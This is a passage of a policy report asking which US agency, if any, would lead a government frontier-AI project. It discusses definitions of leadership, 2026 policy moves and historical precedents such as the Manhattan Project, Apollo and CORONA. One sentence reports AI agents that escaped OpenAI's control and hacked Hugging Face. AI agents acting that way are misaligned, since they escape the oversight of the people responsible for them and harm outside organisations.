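# Would a national-security agency or an allied intelligence coalition lead a government AI project?

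## What a government AI project is and what leading one means

A government AI project is a programme in which a state controls the building of an advanced AI system and takes possession of the result. The United States has announced no such project for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build those systems, but proposals for a state programme continue. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The American candidates to run such a programme include the armed forces, the intelligence services and the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. An alliance of intelligence services could also lead it.

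### The government's present part in frontier AI

The US government now deals with AI companies as a customer, a tester and an occasional regulator. It pays to use their finished models, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists "massive government contracts" among the reasons their executives stay on good terms with the president.

A small centre in the Commerce Department is mainly responsible for testing. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* says the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent institute access to major new models before and after release.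 CIO Dive reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

President Trump then added a second channel by executive order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and code agency, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose whether to let government agencies review them for 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access to frontier models* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

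Binding federal rules are even scarcer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, counts only one aimed specifically at frontier development, President Biden's 2023 order that companies training very large models share their safety-test results. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A voluntary accord followed, signed in September 2026. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for hiring their own auditors and convening their own board committees, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

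### When a project counts as government-led

Between these arrangements and a state programme lies a wide range of possible involvement, so "government project" can mean almost anything unless someone fixes the term. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney had to fix it, because they were asking eleven forecasters and policy experts to put a probability on the event. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) they call a project government-led only if the US government does both of the following:

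- it decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model;
- it acquires the final model, and so decides how to deploy it, or whether to deploy it at all.

They wanted both halves because an AI system can do harm during development as well as after release. A government that controlled only one stage would lack some of the influence that matters.

Officials need only hold the formal authority to start and stop the work, even if a company's staff do all of it. They need not choose the training data or sit in on engineering meetings. Acquiring the model means getting a copy that the government can use as it sees fit. In practice, that is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The company may keep a copy too, and most of the government may never have access to one.

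Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two hypothetical cases that do not qualify as government AI projects. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can halt the run if safety or security breaks down. The president never does, and the company finishes the model and releases it as it likes. This case fails because the government acquires nothing. In the second, a law requires any company whose model has certain militarily important abilities to give the government a copy. This case fails because officials have no part in training the model.

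The paper adds that a combination of the two cases could qualify, which makes the definition looser than the "quite a stringent definition" the paper calls it. For example, a company might conceive, fund, design and train a model under a statute that gives the president a veto over the training run and the Pentagon a copy of the finished model. Many people would call that heavy regulation, but under this definition it could be a government-led project.

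The 2026 order on covered frontier models falls far short of creating a government AI project. If a company opts in, reviewers may test its model, but they cannot stop its training and have no right to use the model for other work.

Whether a project counts as government-led also depends on when the government gets involved. Anderson-Samways and Delaney ask who will build and acquire the first AIR-10, their term for an AI system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster. The project would still count as private if the government seized that system a week after a company completed it, or if the government stayed out of the first AIR-10 and then built a far stronger successor. Three of their participants thought the government would be more likely to acquire a system once it existed and its strategic value was clear. A low probability for a "government-led project" is therefore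 compatible with a good deal of government control over AI later.

### Five forms such a project could take

The definition does not specify who employs the researchers or who owns the building. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches three broad routes to a national project: the government nationalises developers, starts its own project, or enters a public-private partnership. Anderson-Samways and Delaney distinguish five forms that do not overlap. The examples below are invented.

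- Government-led consortium. The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project. Example: the president places research teams from three AI companies and a federal laboratory under a single director, who decides when training begins.
- Single private contractor. One company agrees to develop the system under contract and does the work itself from beginning to end. Example: the Air Force invites bids for a model, and the winner trains it in its own data centres, on the Air Force's schedule, and delivers the weights.
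- Government laboratory. The whole project takes place in one federal laboratory. Example: the Energy Department hires two hundred researchers away from industry and trains the model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.
- Nationalisation midway. One company starts the work and one government laboratory finishes it. Example: four months into a training run, foreign spies break into a company's network, and Congress moves the half-trained model and its engineers into a federal facility.
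- Legal compulsion. The government forces one company to do the work on the company's own premises. Example: a company turns down a military contract, and the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industrial supply in the interest of national defence, to make it accept.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney define a project as beginning with the training run. They therefore count a government takeover of a company as nationalisation only if it happens during the run; a company taken over earlier would become a government laboratory. Whether a company counts as compelled depends on how its contract began. A company that signs under political pressure is still a contractor, even if the president later uses the Defense Production Act to make it prioritise that contract. A laboratory is governmental if an agency owns most of it or if officials make up most of its management or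 board. This includes Lawrence Livermore, although a private partner operates it for the Energy Department.

A project might also change form over time. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a partnership meant to keep the United States ahead could become full nationalisation once the government wants a decisive advantage over other countries.

### What it means to lead

None of the five forms determines which agency is in charge. A consortium, for example, could answer to the Pentagon, the Energy Department or a new office. To identify the agency in charge, Anderson-Samways and Delaney use the idea of primary control. An agency has primary control if it makes most of the decisions about whether and when to start or stop developing the system, and about whether and how to deploy it.

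An agency can do a great deal for a project without meeting that test, and hosting is the clearest example. Suppose Congress approves a national AI project and the training takes place on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee. Energy Department staff run the machine, supply scientific data and guard the site. But a Defense Department official orders each training run, suspends one after a security scare, and decides that military planners will get the finished model first. Defence officials therefore lead the project, although the Energy Department hosts it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney reach the same conclusion about a similar case, in which the Energy Department contributes computing power or data and Defense Department officials make most of the decisions.

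In practice, it may be harder to tell who leads a project. Two participants in the forecasting workshop disagreed about who would hold ultimate control if the Defense Department assisted a project at an Energy Department site. The answer would depend on signatures and reporting lines that the public might never see.

Funding a project is also different from leading it. One department can fund a project that another directs, and Congress always appropriates the money without managing the work. The funding department can influence decisions by threatening to withdraw its money, but that gives it less power than the right to make them.

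An intelligence agency's most likely role in any project would be security, whoever led it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. But the NSA could protect every data centre in a national project without having any say in what the researchers trained there.

A testing agency also informs decisions that someone else makes. But if it could halt training over a bad result, it would hold part of the power to start and stop development, and a series of such vetoes might amount to control in practice.

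Coordinating policy is the easiest role to mistake for leadership, because officials use the same word for it. In CIO Dive, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology criticised the administration's new AI review process, objecting that the Treasury had become "the lead agency acting as a clearinghouse". Such a clearinghouse does not train models. As iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) describes its task, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, does not train them either.

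Primary control is a better test of who leads a project than the name of the agency that houses it, but it has weaknesses. It treats all decisions equally, although one order to deploy a system in a war could matter more than fifty orders to resume training. It also gives no clear answer if one agency governs development and another governs use, which is a natural way to divide the work between a scientific department and a military one. And the president could keep the important decisions in the White House, in which case no department would lead.

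### The candidates

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the US armed forces. It does some research in its own laboratories, pays for much more elsewhere, and buys most of its equipment from private contractors.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, makes and breaks codes, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. This technical work gives it the most obvious claim of any intelligence agency to a role in an AI project.

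The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence community, a group of eighteen organisations that includes NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. The director advises the president and shapes the group's budget and priorities. But most of the agencies belong to other departments, which give them their daily orders. The current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

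The Energy Department owns seventeen national laboratories, which house some of the world's fastest supercomputers and are mostly run by contractors. It is the usual example of a civilian agency that could lead a government AI project, and it already has a programme for applying AI to science, the Genesis Mission.

Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence. For the alliance to lead a project, officials from several of its members would have to share the decisions on training and deployment. An American project that took allied money or let allies use its model would still be led by the United States.

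### The blurred line between civilian and security agencies

Several of these agencies fit poorly into a division between military or intelligence bodies and civilian ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney use that division when they ask whether the Defense Department or a member of the intelligence community would control a government-led project, "as opposed to a different part" of the government.

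NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, as are eight other Defense Department organizations. The June 2026 order gave the Secretary of War a share in designing the tests for frontier models, to be carried out through NSA's director, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If NSA led an AI project, the Pentagon and the intelligence community could each claim the project as its own. This makes no difference to a forecast that counts the two together, but it would matter a great deal to anyone asking whether the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence had the final say.

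The Energy Department is harder to classify. One of its branches, the National Nuclear Security Administration, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and three of its laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) exist largely for that purpose. The department also has an Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which is a member of the intelligence community. If the question Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked their forecasters is read literally, a classified project run by the National Nuclear Security Administration at Los Alamos would count as civilian, but the same project run by the department's small intelligence office would not.

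## Whether there would be a single government-led project

An agency could lead a government AI project only if the government started one, and by December 2026 the US government had not. The forecasters Anderson-Samways and Delaney questioned gave a 34% chance that the government would lead development of the first AIR-10. People who expect a project mostly worry that China will build the most powerful systems first, or that Chinese spies will steal the American ones. Both are good reasons for the government to guard and test what companies build, but weaker reasons for it to take over development.

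### The commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress, with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created.

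The commission wanted private companies to do much of the work. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the project's orders priority with suppliers. The word "acquiring" in the recommendation suggests that the government would get the finished model, which is half of what makes a project government-led. But the recommendation leaves open who would decide when training starts and stops, and which agency would run the programme. The Secretary of Defense's job of getting suppliers to deliver quickly is a supporting one.

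AGI as the commission defines it is also harder to reach than AIR-10. An AI system could make AI researchers ten times faster while still being worse than people at many other tasks. A programme that Congress designed around AGI might therefore start too late to build the first AIR-10.

### How China organises its AI work

According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the US and China as "neck and neck". But the commission was referring to critical technologies in general, with one country or the other ahead in each, so the remark is poor evidence that China is racing to build AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's Substack on AI and geopolitics, called the commission's evidence "threadbare" on the day the report came out.

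The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, makes a more specific claim in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a 2025 memo to the president. The memo lists "at least two national programs" in China that openly aim to reach AGI. The two are institutes in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) does basic research and trains researchers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) draws on cognitive science and neuroscience, and aims to build systems that people can control.

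This is weak evidence for a Chinese Manhattan Project. The memo's sources on the two institutes are the institutes' own websites, and two institutes with different research approaches do not make a single programme. The start-up DeepSeek, not either institute, built V3, the Chinese model that the memo presents as a rival to American ones and that reportedly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. So even if Beijing directs everything that BAAI and BIGAI do, private companies may be doing the work most likely to produce China's first AIR-10.

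Several party and state bodies have authority over the institutes and companies. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, sets national research priorities. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which buy AI from companies and universities. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. Either of the two party commissions could plausibly lead a national project, and the choice between them would matter less than a similar choice would in Washington, because Xi Jinping heads both the party and the Central Military Commission. A secret military programme could also exist, and foreigners might learn of it late.

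The Special Competitive Studies Project judges that China has the advantage in organisation and energy, and the United States in models, chips and private money. China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, against 4,439 in the United States. It has pledged well over $100 billion to its semiconductor industry since the mid-2010s, but American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023. A federal training project would do little by itself to relieve the shortage of electricity.

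In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) use similar facts to argue against the commission. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They point out that training ever larger models requires building power stations and data centres, which China does very well. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and its electricity generation was growing five times as fast as America's. An American crash programme could therefore start a race in the area where China is strongest.

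### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The commission recommended a government AI project. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that one would happen even without such a recommendation.

In his story, AI models improve in a few large jumps, and scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration follows, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or breaks into critical systems on its own. Officials conclude that the technology will decide wars. They may also discover that China has infiltrated the leading American laboratories. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

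Aschenbrenner takes the pattern from two earlier emergencies. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. The government took longer to commit to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first and did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941.

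He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27" and the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28", so a start as late as 2028 would still fit his forecast. In his view, the government need not employ the researchers, and its relationship with them might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But he insists on a government chain of command. A contractor working under one would meet the definition of a government-led project if the government also got the model.

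By December 2026, parts of his sequence had happened roughly on time. Companies had released models capable of advanced cyberattacks, and OpenAI had lost control of AI agents that then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks those hacks and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI.

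But frightened politicians have mostly asked for audits, incident reports and pauses. Aschenbrenner's prediction assumes they would respond to a dangerous technology by building it faster, and fear of China is the main thing that would make them do so. The prediction therefore depends on the same premise as the commission's recommendation. Wiblin, who campaigns for regulation, expects the opposite reaction to the next serious incident and guesses that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". Neither man has a comparable case to base his prediction on, and Congress would probably respond differently to an attack that officials traced to China than to an accident at an American company.

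### The argument from stolen weights

Aschenbrenner thinks that espionage alone would be enough to cause a government project. He doubts that any private company can protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. In his view, adequate security would require help from the US intelligence agencies, with strict vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical protection for the data centres. If the weights were stolen, he argues, the US would lose any lead it had, and with it the extra time for safety work.

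Even if all of this is true, the government might still only guard the project. For the government to lead it, the people who protect the project would have to come to direct it. That could happen, because an agency that vets every researcher and controls the buildings and the network can stop work, and a company under that control might avoid decisions the agency disliked. But this would be an unintended result of the security arrangements, and Congress could prevent it by specifying in law who makes which decisions.

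Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He thinks both parties would support a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a law would give the US government a say over when training may start, but not a copy of the models.

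### Several programmes, or an open one

Even people who want a national effort disagree about whether it should be one project. The Special Competitive Studies Project calls for several "moonshots" at once. Its staff argue that the country can pursue several attempts because AGI, unlike the space race, is not purely a contest of hardware, and that trying different approaches improves the odds that one succeeds.

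In one of the programmes the memo describes, the government would build a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits and army engineers would speed up construction. A general would run it and the president's "AI Czar" would oversee it, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme for Covid vaccines. A temporary committee of scientists and technologists, reporting to the president, would set up the wider group of programmes.

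Under this plan, several agencies could each lead a programme. A general might run the cluster while a civilian department ran another programme, and the agency that mattered for the forecast would be whichever one reached AIR-10 first. The memo says the programmes should acquire AGI "platforms and applications" for national security, and officials could do that by buying finished systems from the companies that built them, so it is also possible that no agency would reach AIR-10 first.

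Whether several programmes are realistic depends on what the leading system costs. Aschenbrenner expects a trillion-dollar cluster and wants the project to use every chip it can find. If he is right, parallel programmes would compete for the same chips, electricity and researchers, and Congress would have a strong reason to merge them. If useful progress comes from cheaper ideas, the case for several programmes is much stronger.

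Chessen and Martell want a single national effort modelled on the Apollo programme, which a civilian agency ran in public. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or about $100 billion at today's scale, so their project would not be a smaller one. They reject the belief that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would give one country a decisive advantage. They see it as a general-purpose technology that will most benefit the country that uses it most widely. They argue that secret military development would make the public distrust AI and slow its use, and they compare AI with nuclear power, which lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs.

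The proposed Apollo-style programme would pay for education, safety research, shared data, new power stations and technical approaches that companies neglect. A government could do all of this while OpenAI and Google still decided when to train their own models, so the programme might not count as a government-led project. If it did, a civilian agency would almost certainly lead it.

Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether AGI would be a wonder weapon. Aschenbrenner compares it with nuclear weapons and says that its civilian uses can wait until the danger has passed. An official who believes him will want secrecy and a military chain of command, while one who believes Chessen and Martell has little reason to want either and may see no need for the state to own a frontier model.

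### Opposition to state control, and the problem of speed

Some writers object to every version. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes, on free-market grounds, both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns companies outright, and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, whereas officials who part-own an industry have to pick companies and technologies. He would deal with AI's dangers through general regulation and broad taxes.

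This is an argument about what the government ought to do, and it affects a forecast only if people in power act on it. Republicans used to be the most likely to do so. But the Trump administration has taken stakes in dozens of companies, and Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute told CBS News that this had happened "on the GOP's watch" (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Free-market principles seem to be a weaker obstacle to a state project than they would have been ten years ago.

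Time may be a bigger obstacle. Wiblin says growing evidence, including a new report from the evaluation group METR, suggests that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The new Congress convenes that January. If it took as long to set up a programme as officials took to get from Einstein's letter to a full-scale bomb effort, the programme would begin in 2029, well after a company might have built the first AIR-10.

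The government could avoid starting from nothing, though, by taking over a company's training run or putting a company under contract. Both would be far quicker than hiring researchers and building data centres. Congress can also act within weeks when it is frightened, as it did during Covid. The lack of time is therefore a strong objection to a new federal laboratory but a much weaker one to nationalisation midway. Time would also matter much less if automated AI research turned out to be ten years away.

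Aschenbrenner sees the same difficulty. He considers government involvement inevitable but its timing uncertain, and he thinks that if the government steps in only at the very end, spies may already have stolen the model weights.

### What the US government did in 2026

In the voluntary accord of 29 September, six technology companies promised President Trump stronger internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. This is supervision that the companies mostly carry out themselves. Hiring an auditor does not give officials the power to halt a training run or take a copy of a model.

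The government's informal power is harder to measure. The Cato Institute objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that no threshold defines a breach. It also reports that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in the year with little justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". In Cato's view, the administration can still, in practice, block a model's release or pull it from the market.

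If so, officials already have some influence over deployment without any statute. This influence is closer to government leadership than the accord itself is, but it relies on threats. A company that gives in still owns its model and can keep training the next one.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, writing on his social network that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. For now, this leaves decisions about training with the companies. It also removes one possible motive for a government project, taking control to slow development. Beating China remains a motive. A president who wants superintelligence quickly could decide that a national project is the fastest way to get it, although he has less reason to think so while the companies are moving fast on their own.

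**Shares in AI companies.** The administration has become a large investor. CBS News cites a Cato count of 41 companies in which it holds stakes, acquired without congressional approval. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 holdings worth about $30 billion, because it counts deals rather than companies and includes rights to buy shares later. The best-known holding is 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

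In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a government fund. Trump has since talked about a stake in Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most frontier models. He told the New York Post, "Maybe I should do it," but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported no decision.

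A 5% shareholder receives dividends and casts 5% of the votes, but it does not decide when to train a model and has no more right to the weights than any other investor. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, which is just short of the majority ownership that Anderson-Samways and Delaney require of a government laboratory. In practice, though, a holder of 50% could block nearly anything, and with a few allies could appoint the board.

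The terms of a stake can matter more than its size. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain company decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let it veto the start of each training run, and a contract signed at the same time could require the company to hand over the model weights. Together these would amount to a government-led project with hardly any public ownership. No official has proposed this combination in the talks reported so far. But the administration has already made some deals under legal authority that Mint's analysts describe as untested, and a president who can make such deals without a new law can make them quickly.

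He can also influence a company without owning any of it. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive in November, after the board had dismissed him.

**Calls to nationalise the companies.** Under full nationalisation, the state would own the models and make the decisions. On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman's column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs. Readers thought he was suggesting a bailout, so three days later he republished the column as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) and explained that the owners should get nothing. He names the Defense Production Act as a possible means of nationalising the companies.

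Ackerman's own account suggests that nationalising AI companies is far from being policy. He wants the American left to "get comfortable" with taking industries from their owners, and he admits that none of the books that inspired him proposed nationalisation. He also complains that the AI business is embedding itself in the "Security State". A left-wing government that shared his views might well take over the companies, but it would be odd for it to hand them to the Pentagon or the NSA.

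Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, a result St. George called sweeping (*Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, 2026). Wiblin puts their totals at no fewer than 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Associated Press expected the new majorities to challenge Trump after two years of Republican control (*Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, 2026), and Claims Journal reported that Democrats planned legislation on AI systems and data centres (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026).

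Democrats have mostly proposed supervising AI companies. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Other Democrats want to make developers liable for harm, or to require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as some banks do. Depending on its terms, a charter could let a regulator stop a company's work.

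A few members of Congress would go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. A compulsory pause would let the government decide when training stops and restarts, which is half of the definition. But its supporters do not ask for the government to receive the models, and a ban that also bound federal agencies would rule out a government superintelligence project.

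Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on Wiblin's totals the Democrats would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Disagreement between Congress and the president would also hinder a national project that depends on new money. Congress would have to appropriate the money and the president would have to want the project, but he favours letting companies press ahead, while many in the new majority want them to slow down. Wiblin sees a better chance in bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, and he would first use one to provide more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre.

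## Who led earlier state science projects

If the US government started an AI project, officials would probably look to earlier projects for a model when deciding which agency should run it. The Army built the first atomic bomb, a new civilian agency put people on the Moon, and the CIA and the Air Force together ran the first spy satellites. The clearest case of a security chief running such a project comes from the Soviet Union, where Stalin gave the atomic project to Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police.

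### The Manhattan Project

Civilians ran the American bomb programme until the middle of 1942. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official history, begins with a small committee of civilian and military members that President Roosevelt set up in October 1939 to study uranium. The next year Roosevelt put it under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator. Bush removed the military members and got a budget that did not depend on the armed forces. In 1941 he persuaded Roosevelt to create a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which answered directly to the president. His reason, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, was that without the president's protection "you couldn't get anything done in that damn town".

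Bush's office approached the Army in March 1942, according to a timeline by the American Institute of Physics, because the work was about to move from laboratories to factories. That May, Bush's advisers still could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended preparing to build plants for all four. Gosling writes that the project went to the Army Corps of Engineers because secrecy favoured one of the armed services and the Corps knew how to build. The choice did not depend on knowledge of the science, and Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, knew no nuclear physics.

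For a few months the two bodies shared the project, and it went badly. Bush's office had about $30 million for university research and the pilot plants, while the Corps had $54 million for engineering, procurement and choosing sites. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, nobody had the authority to settle disputes between them. The scientists wanted to buy a site in Tennessee at once, for example, but Marshall put off the purchase for further study. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and won the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

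From then on the Army had primary control. A committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office oversaw Groves, and Roosevelt made the largest decisions himself, including the December 1942 decision to build full-scale plants. By May 1943 Bush's office no longer had an operating role, although Bush kept his seat on the small group that set policy.

Companies and universities did most of the work on the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the chemical company DuPont took on plutonium production. DuPont's managers were reluctant and told Groves that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, but he won them over with appeals to patriotism. The Chicago physicists who had developed the process were disappointed that a company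 took it over.

The atomic bomb project became far larger when the Army took it over. The Department of Energy puts spending at $0.5 million under Bush's first committee, $14.6 million under his second office and $2.2 billion under the Army. The civilian scientists therefore spent less than 1% of the total to establish that a bomb was probably feasible.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Military control lasted less than five years. After the war, the Army helped draft a bill for managing atomic energy in peacetime. Congress and eventually President Truman rejected it for giving the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence, and up to ten years in prison for security breaches. Groves and Bush supported it. But many of the project's scientists had tolerated military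 control only because of the war, and they lobbied against the bill in Washington until Truman withdrew his support.

A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became law in August 1946, despite Groves's objections that its security rules were weak and that it put the weapons themselves in civilian hands. The Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians with a military liaison committee, took over the government's monopoly on atomic research and production on 1 January 1947.

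The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept making bombs for the military, and contractors kept running the laboratories. The president could also overrule the commissioners. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead, although most of them had advised against a crash programme to build one. An AI project could likewise serve mainly military purposes under a civilian agency, or begin under the Pentagon and move to civilian control once the emergency had passed.

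### Apollo and CORONA

In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower had to decide who would run the American space programme. Several military organisations wanted the job. The Army employed Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers, the Air Force had a plan for putting a man in space, and the Defense Department had just created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which briefly managed most of the country's space work.

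Eisenhower instead followed his science advisers and asked Congress for a civilian agency, NASA. It was built on an existing aeronautics research body that had its own laboratories. He wanted to show the world an open, peaceful programme, and he was tired of rivalry between the armed services. The law left military space projects with the Defense Department.

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, NASA had primary control of Apollo. It chose the spacecraft design, picked the contractors and decided when to launch. It also relied heavily on people from the military. More than 4,000 members of Wernher von Braun's organisation had moved to NASA from the Army in 1960, and an Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, managed Apollo from 1964. Companies such as Boeing and Grumman built the hardware. The programme cost about $25 billion, unadjusted for inflation, and about 400,000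 people worked on it at its peak.

In the same year, Eisenhower approved CORONA, a series of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. The public heard only about a scientific programme called Discoverer. The CIA handled security and bought the cameras with secret funds. The Air Force provided the rockets, launched them and recovered the capsules, and Lockheed, Eastman Kodak and other companies did most of the design and manufacture. After a long run of failures, the first film came back in August 1960. The satellites flew until 1972, and the government did not acknowledge them until 1995.

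The CIA got its share of CORONA mainly because it had run the U-2 spy plane project with the Air Force a few years earlier, quickly, in secret and with a small staff. The Air Force's own plans for spy satellites had meanwhile appeared in the press. The CIA and the Air Force shared the leadership of CORONA, and they argued for years about who controlled the satellites, even after they had set up a joint body, the National Reconnaissance Office, to manage them.

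In the same year, the same president put civilians in charge of the open programme and gave an intelligence agency half of the secret one. The organisations he chose among all used much the same rockets.

### ARPANET and early government AI research

ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, shows how little staff or money an agency may need to lead a project. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, got about $1 million from his director to connect the computers the agency was already funding at universities. Lawrence Roberts managed the design. Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts company, built the machines that passed messages between sites, and researchers and graduate students wrote much of the software. The first two sites exchanged a message in October 1969. ARPA decided what to build, whom to pay and who could join, and in 1975 it handed the working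 network to another defence agency.

ARPA, a Defense Department agency, led the ARPANET project, although the work was mostly unclassified and done mostly by academics. ARPA took on the project because it funded the researchers who would use the network.

The same agency, by then renamed DARPA, later ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, the closest thing the US has had to a government project for general AI. According to Levin and Maas (2020) in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, it spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. They think it failed because DARPA misjudged how far the basic science had advanced. The precedent favours the Defense Department as leader, but only of a research programme, and this one was tiny compared with the atomic bomb project.

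### Operation Warp Speed

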